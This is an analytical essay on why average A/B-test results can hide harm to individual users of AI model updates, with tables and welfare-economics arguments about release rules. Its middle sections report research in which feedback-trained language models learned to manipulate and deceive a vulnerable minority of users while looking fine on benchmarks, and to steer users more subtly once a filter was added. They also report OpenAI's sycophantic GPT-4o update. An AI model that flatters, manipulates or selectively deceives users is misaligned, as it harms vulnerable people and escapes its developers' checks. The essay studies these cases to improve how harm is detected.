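An experiment on giving up ChatGPT shows how little a small average effect tells us about individuals. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular users in the United States to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block the assistants' websites. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.099 standard deviations of the loneliness scores measured before the experiment (p = 0.028). Because the treatment is the removal of AI, a gain means that someone was less lonely without it.

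If individual gains follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of s, the share of people who gain is Φ(0.10/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Standard deviation of individual gains | Share who gain | Worst-tenth average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84% | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | 66% | −0.34 |
| 0.5 | 58% | −0.78 |
| 1 | 54% | −1.65 |

We can't tell from the average alone which row is closest to the truth. If we don't assume a bell curve, a few large gains could even have improved the average while most people became lonelier.

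Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. A p-value of 0.028 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval for the average gain of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. If the individual gains have a standard deviation of 0.5, the share of users who gain could be anywhere from 51% to 65%.

Zhao and colleagues also asked the two-week group to describe how their social interactions had changed. In 41.5% of the answers, people described an improvement, in 42.3% little or no change, and in 8.8% worse or mixed interactions. Social interactions can improve without making someone less lonely, and some of the changes might have happened anyway, so these percentages don't show what shares of people gained, were unaffected and lost.

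The experiment may have missed some of the people who would have lost the most. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who depended on it for work or emotional support would probably have refused. In addition, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, but only 74% of the one-day group did. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this difference, assuming that the data they had collected could account for who dropped out.

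The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but did not depend on how much time they spent with it each day. The experiment found no significant effect on people's emotional state or broader measures of wellbeing, so even someone who became less lonely may not have been better off overall.

### Why a proven case would be hard to find

None of these studies randomly assigned people to an old or a new version of the same language model. Researchers outside the AI companies can give people an assistant or take it away, but they usually can't control which version a company's customers get. Developers can, and they routinely run such tests, but they have little reason to publish results showing that an update left many customers worse off.

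Even a published A/B test would seldom show whether an update left most users worse off, because the bounds on that share are usually wide. Suppose users' scores under the old model follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, and an update lowers the scores of 90% of users by 1 point and raises the rest by 20, regardless of their old scores. Even with unlimited users, the test's lower bound on the share made worse off would be less than 0.1%.

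The test could not prove that most users lost unless the typical loss were very large. If 90% of users lost 40 points and the rest gained 400, the average would rise by 4 points and the lower limit on the share who lost would be about 60%. But 40 points is two standard deviations, and users would probably complain about a loss that large long before anyone analysed the test. Small losses spread over most users are much harder to notice or prove.

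Recorded characteristics can raise the lower limit on the share of people made worse off, as they did in the French job-counselling experiment. But to prove that a language-model update left most users worse off, a developer would need either unusually good predictors of each user's outcomes or repeated measurements of the same users with both versions. Few published studies have either, so we would probably see no proven case even if such updates were common.

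## Severe harm to a few users when most are better off

An update can benefit almost everyone and still do more harm than good. Suppose that over a year a new model saves 999 of every 1,000 users one hour each. The remaining user relies on a confident but wrong answer, loses their job as a result and ends up 2,000 hours worse off, about a year of full-time work. The median effect is +1 hour and the share made worse off is 0.1%, but the average effect is (999 − 2,000)/1,000 = −1.001 hours. The worst-tenth average is about −19 hours, although 99% of the users in that tenth gain an hour.

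### How a test misses a rare victim

If the developer gives the new model to 500 users, the chance that none of them is a victim is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. The table shows what the developer would measure, assuming for simplicity that users' hours don't vary for any other reason.

| Victims among the 500 users | Chance | Measured average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.6% | +1 |
| 1 | 30.3% | −3.0 |
| 2 | 7.6% | −7.0 |
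| 3 or more | 1.4% | −11.0 or lower |

Over many such tests, the measured effects would average −1.001, so the method is unbiased. But no single test can give a figure close to that.

A confidence interval doesn't help much, because the developer calculates it from the spread of the same sample. If the sample contains no victims, the measured spread is zero and the gain of 1 hour looks certain. With one victim, the 95% interval runs from about −11 to +5 hours, which many developers would read as "no clear effect". The loss is statistically significant only if at least five of the 500 users are victims, which happens in fewer than one test in 5,000. With 30,000 users on the new model, the chance of a significant loss is about 84%.

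The developer could instead look for victims directly. If a fraction p of users are victims, the chance of finding none among n users is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So a developer who finds no victims among n users can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. For 500 users the limit is 0.6%, six times the true rate in the example. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 users.

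These limits matter more for products with many users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on an update it withdrew in 2025. If a test with 100,000 users had found no victims, the upper limit under the rule of three would still have been 15,000 victims among those 500 million. The rule also assumes the developer recognises every case. If reviewers notice only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

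### Heavy tails

In the example, every victim loses the same amount. Real losses vary and may have a heavy tail. Suppose that among the users an update harms, the share who lose more than x hours is 1/x^1.1, for any x of 1 or more. This is a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails. Half of these users lose less than 1.9 hours, but the average loss is 11 hours. The worst-hit 1 in 500 account for 57% of all the hours lost, and the worst-hit one in a million for 28%.

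A sample of 500 harmed users has a 37% chance of including nobody from the worst-hit 1 in 500. In that case, the expected average loss in the sample is only about 4.8 hours. Halving the typical error of the sample mean takes about 2,000 times as many users with this distribution, compared with four times as many with ordinary data. The usual formula for a confidence interval doesn't apply, because the standard deviation is infinite.

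Real losses have an upper limit because a year has only 8,760 hours. The error will therefore shrink at the usual rate, but only once the samples are large enough to include many of the worst cases.

### Capping, logarithms and dropped outliers

Analysts often deal with extreme values by capping them, dropping them or taking logarithms of the data before averaging. These methods make the result more stable, but they change what the analyst is estimating.

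In the example, suppose every user loses 10 hours a year to the old model's mistakes. With the new model, 999 users lose 9 hours each and one loses 2,010. The table covers all 1,000 users, so none of the differences come from sampling error.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.001 hours worse |
| Capping each user's loss from the update at 10 hours | 0.989 hours better |
| Dropping the most extreme 1% of effects at each end | 1 hour better |
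| Averaging the logarithms of hours lost | 9.5% better |

Capping losses at any value below 999 hours turns the average loss into a gain. A figure capped at 10 hours correctly measures what the average would be if no loss counted for more than that, but it doesn't measure the actual average. Dropping outliers removes the harmed user from the data entirely.

A logarithmic scale compares outcomes by their ratio instead of their difference. On this scale, the victim's loss is about 50 times as large as another user's gain, instead of 2,000 times. Taking logarithms can also make a loss count for more, as it would if the outcome were income and one user's income fell almost to zero.

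There are good reasons to remove some extreme values, such as records from automated accounts or a broken timer. But an analyst who sets a cap before the test can't know whether the values above it will be errors or will come from users who were badly harmed. Someone has to look at those records before discarding them, and check whether the group using the new model has more such records.

### Models that learn whom they can please

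A training method can itself cause rare harm by producing a model that behaves well with most people and badly with a vulnerable minority. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama 3 8B, a small language model, talk to users simulated by other language models, which rated each answer thumbs up or thumbs down. They then trained Llama on those ratings and repeated the process several times.

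In one setting, Williams and colleagues simulated users who asked for support with personal problems. They set up 2% of these users to reward answers that encouraged harmful behaviour. Background descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% seemed independent. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour among the 2% and gave the others appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would disappear with an even smaller minority.

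If such a model harmed every vulnerable user and nobody else, a reviewer reading random conversations would find a problem in only one of every 50. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, Williams and colleagues found no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users. Average satisfaction would rise because the vulnerable users liked the answers. Averaging their satisfaction separately would not reveal the harm either, so the developer would have to measure what happened to them afterwards.

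Williams and colleagues had limited success in preventing the problem. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in a simulated booking service the trained model then steered users more subtly instead of lying openly. Similar harmful behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The models were all small ones from 2024, and no real people took part, so the experiments can't show how common the pattern is in products.

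In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week of December 2025. Other Claude models rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. A severe rating for beliefs might mean that the assistant had confirmed a delusion.

About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had the potential to severely distort the user's beliefs. Anthropic gives the rates for value judgements and actions as about 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 6,000. Signs that harm had occurred were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% the user seemed to have taken an action that conflicted with their own values. Sharma and colleagues regard these two figures as lower limits, since many people never return to a conversation to report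 what happened.

As in the simulations, users tended to like the risky conversations, giving a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings fell below the usual level when users appeared to have acted against their own values, but stayed high when they appeared to have acted on false beliefs. A developer who relied on ratings would therefore miss some of the most serious cases.

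The study does not show that training on feedback caused any of this. It also counts conversations rather than people. If the risk were the same in every conversation, someone who had 200 in a year would have a 14% chance that at least one of them had severe potential to distort beliefs. The cases are probably concentrated among fewer people, because the risk depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

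Sharma and colleagues also found that risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They do not attribute the rise to those models, because the data came from conversations that users chose to rate, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

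OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

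Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use suggested that they liked the new version. The company's automated evaluations generally looked good too, but none of the evaluations it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

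OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. A developer who both trains and evaluates a model on user ratings is likely to miss the sycophancy, because users who rate flattery highly in training will probably do the same in the evaluation.

OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test and no estimate of how many people the update harmed. The case doesn't prove that most users gained while a few suffered. Flattery may have left a large number of people slightly worse off. The case does show that a developer can get good average results from a test and decide within days that the update is unsafe to keep. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the A/B tests look good.

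### How often distress appears and how often a model causes it

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis. The last column shows how much an update to GPT-5 and other safeguards reduced the rate of responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in poor responses |
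|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% |

In the second row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The categories overlap, so the rows can't be added. Sharma and colleagues cite 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.15% of that is 1.2 million people.

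Such low rates are hard to measure. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 unaffected users would produce a rate of 0.1% from false alarms alone, which is more than the estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases.

The first two columns show how often distress appears, and many of these people would be in distress even if they didn't use ChatGPT. The last column gives only the relative reduction in poor responses to them. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% of responses or from 0.1% to 0.035%, so readers can't calculate how many poor responses remain. None of the columns shows how often the model causes or worsens a crisis.

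Other developers' figures have the same gap. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. It did not report how often real users have such conversations. The closest figure is from Sharma and colleagues, who found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 Claude conversations.

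More recent figures cover the model's behaviour or how much people use it. Anthropic studied conversations from March and April 2026 in which people sought personal guidance from Claude, and reported that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but that just under 2% chat for more than three hours without a break. Long use is not in itself evidence of harm.

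To find out whether an update causes crises, a developer would have to count them in an A/B test. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal intent in a given week with the old model, and 0.165% do with the new one. Among 800 million users, that increase would be 120,000 more people a week. The developer would need about 1.1 million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Even a detected increase might not reflect harm, because people may confide more in a model that seems more sympathetic.

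### Grief after an update

Some users suffer from losing the old model, however good the new one is. In the *Harvard Gazette* article *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) describes research on this by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They studied 54,861 posts on Reddit forums about ChatGPT and Replika, an AI companion app.

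In February 2023 Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic role-play from the app. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which some users found colder than its predecessor. The researchers compared posts from the 30 days before and after each event. They classified each post by tone and main emotion, and checked whether it expressed loss or mentioned mental health.

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
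| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. In a separate study covered by The Decoder, Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts from people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o after GPT-5 replaced it, and found similar expressions of grief. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for a time after the protests.

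These are shares of posts, so they don't show how many users were upset. Suppose 100 forum members each write one post a month, and 13 of those posts are negative. If four members each add ten negative posts after an update, the negative share rises to 38%. De Freitas also cautions that Reddit users are more likely to be heavy users, and that the wording of a post is not a clinical diagnosis. There was no comparison group, so other events in the same months could explain part of the change. But the negative share rose sharply after both updates, so the updates probably upset at least some people.

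A developer who compares the two models' answers side by side would miss this kind of harm, because the judges aren't attached to either model. An A/B test could detect it, because it takes the old model away from some users, but only if the developer asks those users how they feel and includes enough who are attached to the old model.

### Stopping a test that harms a hidden subgroup

Developers and medical researchers often check the results partway through an experiment and stop it if the treatment seems harmful. The usual stopping rules use the average effect across all participants. Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, simulated a trial with 2,000 participants and one check halfway through. The treatment harmed 10% of participants by one standard deviation and had no effect on the rest. A standard rule, O'Brien–Fleming, stopped the trial less than 20% of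 the time.

The rule stops a trial with one such check if the measured harm divided by its standard error exceeds 2.37. Halfway through the trial, the expected value of this ratio for all participants is only about 1.6, because the unaffected 90% dilute the harm. For the harmed 10% alone, it would be about 5, even though they number only about 100 by then.

The researchers don't know in advance who belongs to the harmed group. Adam and colleagues' method, called CLASH, tries to infer this from recorded characteristics such as age. It first uses machine learning to estimate how much the treatment harms each participant, leaving out that participant's own result so that bad luck doesn't look like harm. It then gives each participant a weight:

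weight = 1 − Φ((δ − h) / s)

Here h is the estimated harm, s is its standard error, and δ is a small amount of harm, usually the smallest that the researchers care about. Φ is the bell-curve function used earlier. If δ is 0.1 and s is 0.2, a participant with an estimated harm of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.98, and one with an estimated harm of zero gets 0.31. The researchers then apply their usual stopping rule to the weighted data, so that people who were probably harmed count for more.

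Adam and colleagues prove that with enough participants, CLASH is more likely than the standard approach to stop a trial that harms only some people, while still limiting unnecessary stops. But CLASH needs characteristics that distinguish the people harmed, and enough affected people to learn from. If an update harms 1 user in 1,000, a test with 500 users would include only 0.5 harmed users on average, so no stopping rule could help. Stopping also takes the benefit away from the people who were helped, and Adam and colleagues note that it may be better to end the experiment only for the group it harms.

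### Targeted sampling and incident reports

Reviewers can find rare harm faster if they look where it is most likely. Sharma and colleagues used a small model to discard conversations that carried almost no risk, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model to rate the rest. In a validation test, the first step kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered.

A developer can still estimate the overall rate if it also checks a random sample of the conversations the filter discarded. Suppose a filter flags 5,000 of a million conversations, and reviewers find harm in 600 of them. They also read 10,000 of the other 995,000 and find two more cases, which suggests about 200 in that group. The estimated total is 800, or 0.08%. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only two cases in the sample, because the true number among the unflagged conversations could be anything from about 25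 to 720 by chance alone.

Tests of deliberately difficult cases can't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI built its newer mental-health tests around situations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Such tests are better for comparing two versions of a model. On one set of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the earlier version.

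Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, as user feedback helped to do after the GPT-4o release. They can't show how common a problem is, because most people never file a report. But in an A/B test with equal groups, the developer can compare the number of reports from each. For example, 12 people might report serious harm with the new model and three with the old one. If users of both models filed reports at the same rate, the new model would receive at least 12 of the 15 reports only 1.8% of the time.

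User reports are least useful when the harm itself stops people from noticing it. In the Claude study, most users who appeared to have acted on false beliefs still held those beliefs at the end of the conversation, so they would have had no reason to complain.

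## Whether the average, the majority or the worst-affected should decide

A developer who knew how each update affected every user would still have to decide which updates to release. The table applies three possible rules to three updates. The floor of −2 in the last column is arbitrary.

| Update | Release if the average effect is positive | Release if most users gain | Release if the worst-tenth average is at least −2 |
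|---|---|---|---|
| 90% lose 1 point, 10% gain 20 | Yes (+1.1) | No (10% gain) | Yes (−1) |
| 90% gain 1 point, 10% lose 5 | Yes (+0.4) | Yes (90% gain) | No (−5) |
| 51% gain 1 point, 49% lose 100 | No (−48.5) | Yes (51% gain) | No (−100) |

### A user who does not know their place

The best-known argument for the average comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose someone must choose between the old and the new model without knowing which user they will be, and is equally likely to be any of them. With the first update in the table, they have a 90% chance of losing 1 point and a 10% chance of gaining 20, for an expected gain of 1.1 points. In a 1955 passage quoted in the online post *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, Harsanyi concluded that a rational person in this position would judge a society by "the arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals".

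Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out the premises of the argument:

1. One option is at least as good as another if a rational and sympathetic observer, with an equal chance of taking anyone's place, would like it at least as much.
2. The observer follows expected utility theory. They give each outcome a number, called its utility, and choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average.
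3. When the observer imagines being a particular user, they take on that user's tastes, and so rank the options by how good they are for that user.

The equal chance in the first premise is open to dispute, because real users know a lot about themselves. If an update makes a model better at writing Python and worse at writing Welsh, a novelist who writes in Welsh can expect to lose from it, whatever happens to the average user. Harsanyi would answer that the observer must not know their own place, because people who know it tend to favor themselves.

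In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) reject the device for a different reason. They say it violates the separateness of persons, an objection they trace to the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A person may accept an extra hour of work today to save themselves three hours tomorrow. But saving one user three hours does nothing for another user who has lost one.

### Whether the metric measures welfare

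Even someone who accepts all three premises has a reason to maximise only average utility, which can fall while the average of whatever the developer measured rises. Suppose ten users each have an income of 10, and after an update nine of them earn 9 and one earns 20. Mean income rises to 10.1. If utility is the logarithm of income, so that doubling anyone's income adds the same amount of utility, mean utility falls from 2.303 to 2.277, as it would if everyone's income were cut to 9.75.

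The result also depends on where people start. If nine users lose 1 and one gains 20, the mean logarithm rises when everyone starts at 10 but falls when everyone starts at 5. A developer therefore can't work out the change in average welfare from the individual effects alone.

The logarithm is a concave function, meaning each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that if utility is a concave function of a person's well-being, Harsanyi's argument leads to prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off. For this reason, the economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism by itself.

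To get from the theorem to the plain average of well-being, we also have to assume that people should be neutral about risks to their well-being. A moderately happy person would then be indifferent between staying that way and a coin toss that either doubles their well-being or reduces it to zero. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk admit that this seems implausible at first. They suggest defending it indirectly, on the grounds that Harsanyi's premises require everyone to have the same attitude to risk and neutrality is the most natural choice.

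A developer who relies on the average has to argue that a point on the metric is worth about the same to every user. This is easier to argue when the metric is minutes saved on similar tasks than when it is income.

### Whether gains and losses even out over many updates

Another argument for the average is that users go through many updates, so those who lose from one will gain from others. Zerbe's *A Foundation for Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2023) calls this the "consent justification" and credits it to the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. Polinsky's *Probabilistic Compensation Criteria* (1972) discusses a "multiple-change approach" and a general probabilistic framework for judging changes that create losers.

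The table shows a test of the argument on a series of updates that each give a tenth of users 20 points and take 1 point from everyone else. Each update has an average effect of +1.1 points. The last three columns show the share of users who are worse off overall.

| Number of updates | Winners drawn at random each time | A fifth of users win far more often | The same tenth always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
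| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 62% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 48% | 90% |
| 100 | 2% | 71% | 90% |

When the winners are random, a single win is enough to put a user ahead after 20 updates, and 88% of users have had at least one by then. But after 22 updates, a user with only one win is a point behind, and the share of users worse off is back up to 34%.

In the third column, a fifth of users have a 40% chance of winning with each update and the rest have a 2.5% chance. Those with the lower chance lose almost half a point per update on average. A few early wins put some of them ahead for a while, but as the updates continue, the share of all users who are worse off climbs towards 80%.

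In *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, Zerbe and Scott used simulations to test the argument for public projects whose benefits exceed their costs. Randomly chosen people shared each project's benefits, and everyone paid for it through income tax. After about 20 projects, roughly 90% of people were ahead. More projects didn't raise that figure, because the top tenth of earners paid about 70% of the costs. When everyone paid the same amount, the share of people ahead soon reached 100%. Even when 40% of the projects cost more than they were worth, 78% of people came out ahead on average.

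Zerbe and Scott drew each project's cost at random between zero and just below its benefit, so total benefits were about twice total costs. An update that barely raises the average would need many more repetitions to have the same result.

Zerbe and Scott also ran simulations in which past winners were more likely to win again. When each win or loss changed a person's chances by less than 10%, at least 90% of people came out ahead in 91% of the simulations. When the limit was 30%, that happened in only 60% of them. They accept that winners are not really random, but argue that the conclusion still holds if the same people are slightly more likely to keep winning.

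Model updates could repeatedly favor the same users, because a developer who chooses updates by their average effect per request will favor the heaviest users every time. Later gains may also come too late to make up for a loss. It takes more than eight years to release 100 monthly updates, and users who leave after a bad one never receive the later gains. Someone who loses a job because of one update may never make up the loss through small improvements in later ones. And if outcomes compound, as wealth does, updates with a positive average effect every month can still leave most users worse off.

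Some people also have little to gain from any change. An economist writing on Econlib (2009) called it crazy to claim that efficient policies benefit literally everyone in the long run, because among billions of people, some have very unusual preferences and are already extremely satisfied. Similarly, an update can only hurt a user whose work the old model already does perfectly.

### The case for the majority

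Supporters of a majority test can appeal to the separateness of persons, but that principle supports letting each user choose. One user's gain doesn't cancel another's loss, the winners don't compensate the losers, and nobody can consent on someone else's behalf. These are good objections to relying on the average, but they also apply to a majority test, because if 51% of users gain, the other 49% still lose without compensation or consent.

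A better argument for a majority test is that it doesn't require comparing the size of one person's gain with the size of another's loss. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins objected that such comparisons were unscientific, as Zerbe recounts. The test uses only the direction of each effect, so changing the scale doesn't change the result. In the income example, taking logarithms turned a rise in the average into a fall, but nine of the ten users lost on either scale.

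The test's weakness is that it doesn't account for the size of gains and losses, even when the difference is obvious. An update passes if 51% of users gain 1 point and the other 49% lose 100, although the average change is a loss of about 48.5 points.

Accepting every update that helps most users can leave everyone worse off, even if different users lose each time. Suppose users fall into three equal groups, and each update gives two groups 1 point and takes 10 from the third. If each group loses once in three updates, every user gains 2 points and loses 10, ending up 8 points worse off. A developer who required a positive average would have rejected all three updates.

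A developer could require more than a bare majority. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) argues that averages can leave out important facts about who gains and who loses. It develops a version of utilitarianism that describes what a society does instead of what it prefers, and uses it to justify measures based on quantiles of the individual effects. For example, if the developer required the 10th percentile to be zero or higher, no more than 10% of users could lose. The 51% update would fail, but an update that left 9% of users 1,000 points worse off each could still pass.

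### A decision rule based on medians

*Median Optimal Treatment Regimes* (Liu and Kennedy, 2021) proposes treating a group of people with the same recorded characteristics only if the group's median outcome is higher with the treatment than without it. It scores a whole policy by averaging these group medians over the population.

Their main example is a job-training programme for a population in which half the people have college degrees. The outcome is the change in a person's income. Training has no effect on graduates, whose incomes rise by about 9 either way. Non-graduates see no change on average without training, but with it 20% of them gain about 22 and 80% lose about 5.

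The mean among non-graduates rises by 0.2 × 22 − 0.8 × 5 = 0.4, so a planner who compares means would train them. Their median falls from 0 to about −4.7, so a planner who follows Liu and Kennedy's rule would not. Liu and Kennedy want decisions that a few extreme results can't change. An analyst can also often estimate a median more precisely than a mean when outcomes have a heavy tail.

Liu and Kennedy also explain why the developer shouldn't simply maximise the median of the whole population. In the example, training non-graduates raises that median from 4.5 to about 8.2, because the few big winners overtake the graduates. But if the graduates' incomes had fallen by about 4 regardless of the training decision, training non-graduates would have lowered the median. The best decision for non-graduates would then change, even though the training affects them exactly as before. They regard this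 as a kind of unfairness between groups.

Their rule compares the medians of outcomes, not the median of the individual effects, so it doesn't guarantee that most people in a group gain. In the job-training example the two agree, because the outcomes are so far apart that nearly 80% of non-graduates must lose. But if the five users in the earlier example formed one group, the rule would give them the update, even though four of them lose.

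### Judging the outcomes or the changes

In the five-user example, Imbens and Wooldridge would judge the update by comparing the distribution of outcomes with and without it, while Kallus would ask how it changes each user's outcome. Kallus accepts that any policymaker who simply prefers higher outcomes would release the update.

Suppose the users in the example already have the new model and the developer is considering a return to the old one. Four users would gain half a point and one would lose 4.5. The return would pass a majority test, but the average and the worst-tenth average would both count against it. A strict no-harm rule would block both the update and its reversal.

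Someone who compares only the distribution of outcomes under each model reaches the same conclusion whichever model came first, while someone who counts losses gives special weight to what users already have. That weight makes sense if users have built their work around the old model, because adapting takes effort that a comparison of outcomes may leave out. It makes less sense if the old model came out only a month ago and helped its users by luck.

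The people who are worst off are often not the people an update affects worst. In the five-user example, the lowest outcome rises from 1 to 1.5, so a rule that gives priority to the worst off would favor the update. A wealthy user who loses a lot of money could be the worst-affected person and still be richer than everyone else. Prioritarianism therefore supports protecting the worst-affected when their loss also leaves them badly off, but not in every case.

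### Deciding as if one knew who will lose

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue for protecting people who will end up badly off, even when nobody yet knows who they are. In their main example, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger gives them a medicine. She can produce only one of two kinds. The first leaves both children with considerably impaired vision (a utility of 0.8 each). The second gives one child perfect vision (1) and leaves the other severely impaired (0.65), and each child is equally likely to be the one with perfect vision.

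The risky medicine gives each child an expected utility of 0.825, so it seems better for both. But the stranger knows that it will leave one of them at 0.65. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that helping the worse-off child matters more here than the larger total, so she would choose the equal medicine if she knew that child would be Bill, and also if she knew it would be Adam. Since she would choose it in either case, they conclude that she should choose it now, without knowing which child it would be.

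Suppose an update saves 999 of every 1,000 users 3 hours each, but the remaining user loses a job, counted as 2,000 hours. A user who doesn't know which group they will be in can expect to gain about an hour. Under Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle, the developer should ask whether it would release the update if it knew which user would lose the job. If the answer is no, whoever that user is, it should not release the update. But a developer who thinks that 2,997 hours saved outweigh one lost job could answer yes, so the principle doesn't determine how much weight a severe loss should get.

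The argument also has limits that Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge. It does not apply when everyone will gain or lose together, because then nobody loses while others gain. An unequal result might also be less unfair if everyone had an equal chance of the good outcome, though users of a model seldom do.

They are more cautious about a decision-maker whom people have asked to act in their expected interest, such as a doctor advising a patient. A company selling an assistant to individual customers may be more like the doctor than the stranger. However, the children lose nothing they would otherwise have had, whereas an update can leave a user worse off than before.

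The strictest way to protect the worst-affected is to forbid any update that harms anyone. Economists call a change that benefits someone and harms nobody a Pareto improvement. Zerbe and Scott consider the Pareto test useless in practice because policy changes almost always create losers. In a product with 100 million users, an update that harms one in a million would harm about 100 people. The rule could also have stopped OpenAI from withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update if the withdrawal left anyone worse off.

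A less extreme rule gives the worst-affected extra weight:

score = (1 − w) × average effect + w × worst-tenth average

With w = 0.25, an update that gives 90% of users 1 point and takes 5 points from the other 10% scores −0.95, so the developer rejects it. An update that takes 1 point from 90% of users and gives the other 10% 20 points scores +0.58, so the developer accepts it. A majority test would reverse both decisions. Choosing w is a moral judgment, as is choosing how much weight the Atkinson index puts on low outcomes.

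### Alternatives to giving everyone the same model

Much of this conflict exists only because the developer gives every user the same version. The developer could let people keep the old model, as OpenAI did for a time with GPT-4o. The table uses the earlier example of an update that makes 90% of users 1 point worse off and 10% of them 20 points better off. Two of its rows show the results if only 30% of the users who would benefit from switching do so.

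| How the developer releases the update | Average effect | Share made worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the new model | +1.1 | 90% |
| New model by default, 30% of losers switch back | +1.37 | 63% |
| Old model by default, 30% of winners switch to the new one | +0.6 | 0% |
| Every user chooses the version that is better for them | +2.0 | 0% |

The choice of default therefore raises the same conflict between the average and the majority, because defaulting to the new model gives the higher average while defaulting to the old one protects more people.

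Letting users choose works only if they can tell which version is better for them. Zerbe favors respecting people's choices, presuming that fully informed people usually know best what is good for them. Users of a flattering model may not be fully informed. In the Claude study, people gave unusually good ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, so those most at risk might choose the more harmful version. Keeping two models running also costs money, and one user's choice can affect others, such as colleagues who review the code the chosen model produces.

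The developer could instead choose a model for each subgroup. If only subgroups with a positive average effect get the new model, no recorded group loses on average. Kallus warns that using all the available characteristics is usually impractical because of operational problems, effects that change over time, and ethical or reputational concerns. For example, customers might object if their age decided which model they got. The developer still has to choose between the mean and the median within each subgroup, as with the non-graduates in the job-training example.

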